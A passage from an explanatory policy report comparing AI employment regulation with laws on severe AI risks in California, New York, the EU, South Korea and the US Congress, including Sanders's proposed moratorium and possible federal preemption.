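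| South Korean AI Basic Act | Both | Enacted | Little |

The measures most likely to get beginners hired are ordinary youth employment schemes that governments could have introduced even without AI. Most rules specifically about AI and work protect current employees or collect information. This is close to what Leicht predicted, although fears about jobs have so far led to more administrative rules than political spectacle.

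Rules on AI and jobs have mostly advanced at the same time as rules on severe AI risks, but through separate bills. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the state's law on the most advanced models and vetoed a bill to stop employers relying on software to dismiss people. A year later he signed that bill's successor, SB 947. On the same day he signed a law requiring gene synthesis companies to check their customers, a safeguard against engineered diseases, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). New York also has both kinds of law, and enacted its safety rules for the largest AI developers in December 2025. Neither kind of rule seems to have crowded out the other in these states, but neither depended on the other's supporters to pass. Both kinds may have passed because these states have Democratic legislatures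 that like regulating technology companies.

The laws that combine the two kinds of rule are weak evidence for a coalition built on anger over jobs. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and its workplace rules came from concern about discrimination and surveillance. South Korea's law is also a general statute on AI. Sanders's proposed moratorium is the clearest attempt to use worries about jobs to win rules on severe risks, and it has not passed.

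Some politicians work on both job losses and severe risks. Hawley, who co-sponsored the bill on reporting AI job losses, also introduced a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in 2025 that would require developers to have advanced models evaluated before release. On 2 December 2026 Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), he was to argue that human survival is at stake as well as the economy. He plans to reintroduce legislation next year to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence. His emphasis has moved from jobs towards severe risks, a shift safety campaigners hope their new allies will make.

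Rules on severe AI risks and rules on AI at work could start to compete in the new Congress. WilmerHale expects hearings on chip exports, military uses of AI, cyberattacks and how companies test their models, all of which are closer to severe risks than to graduate hiring. A federal law on advanced models might also override state laws on AI. The FRONTIER Act contains such a clause, which Hashim expects Congress to narrow. If the final clause covered workplaces, Congress could make the most powerful models safer while cancelling the protections that California's unions won in September.
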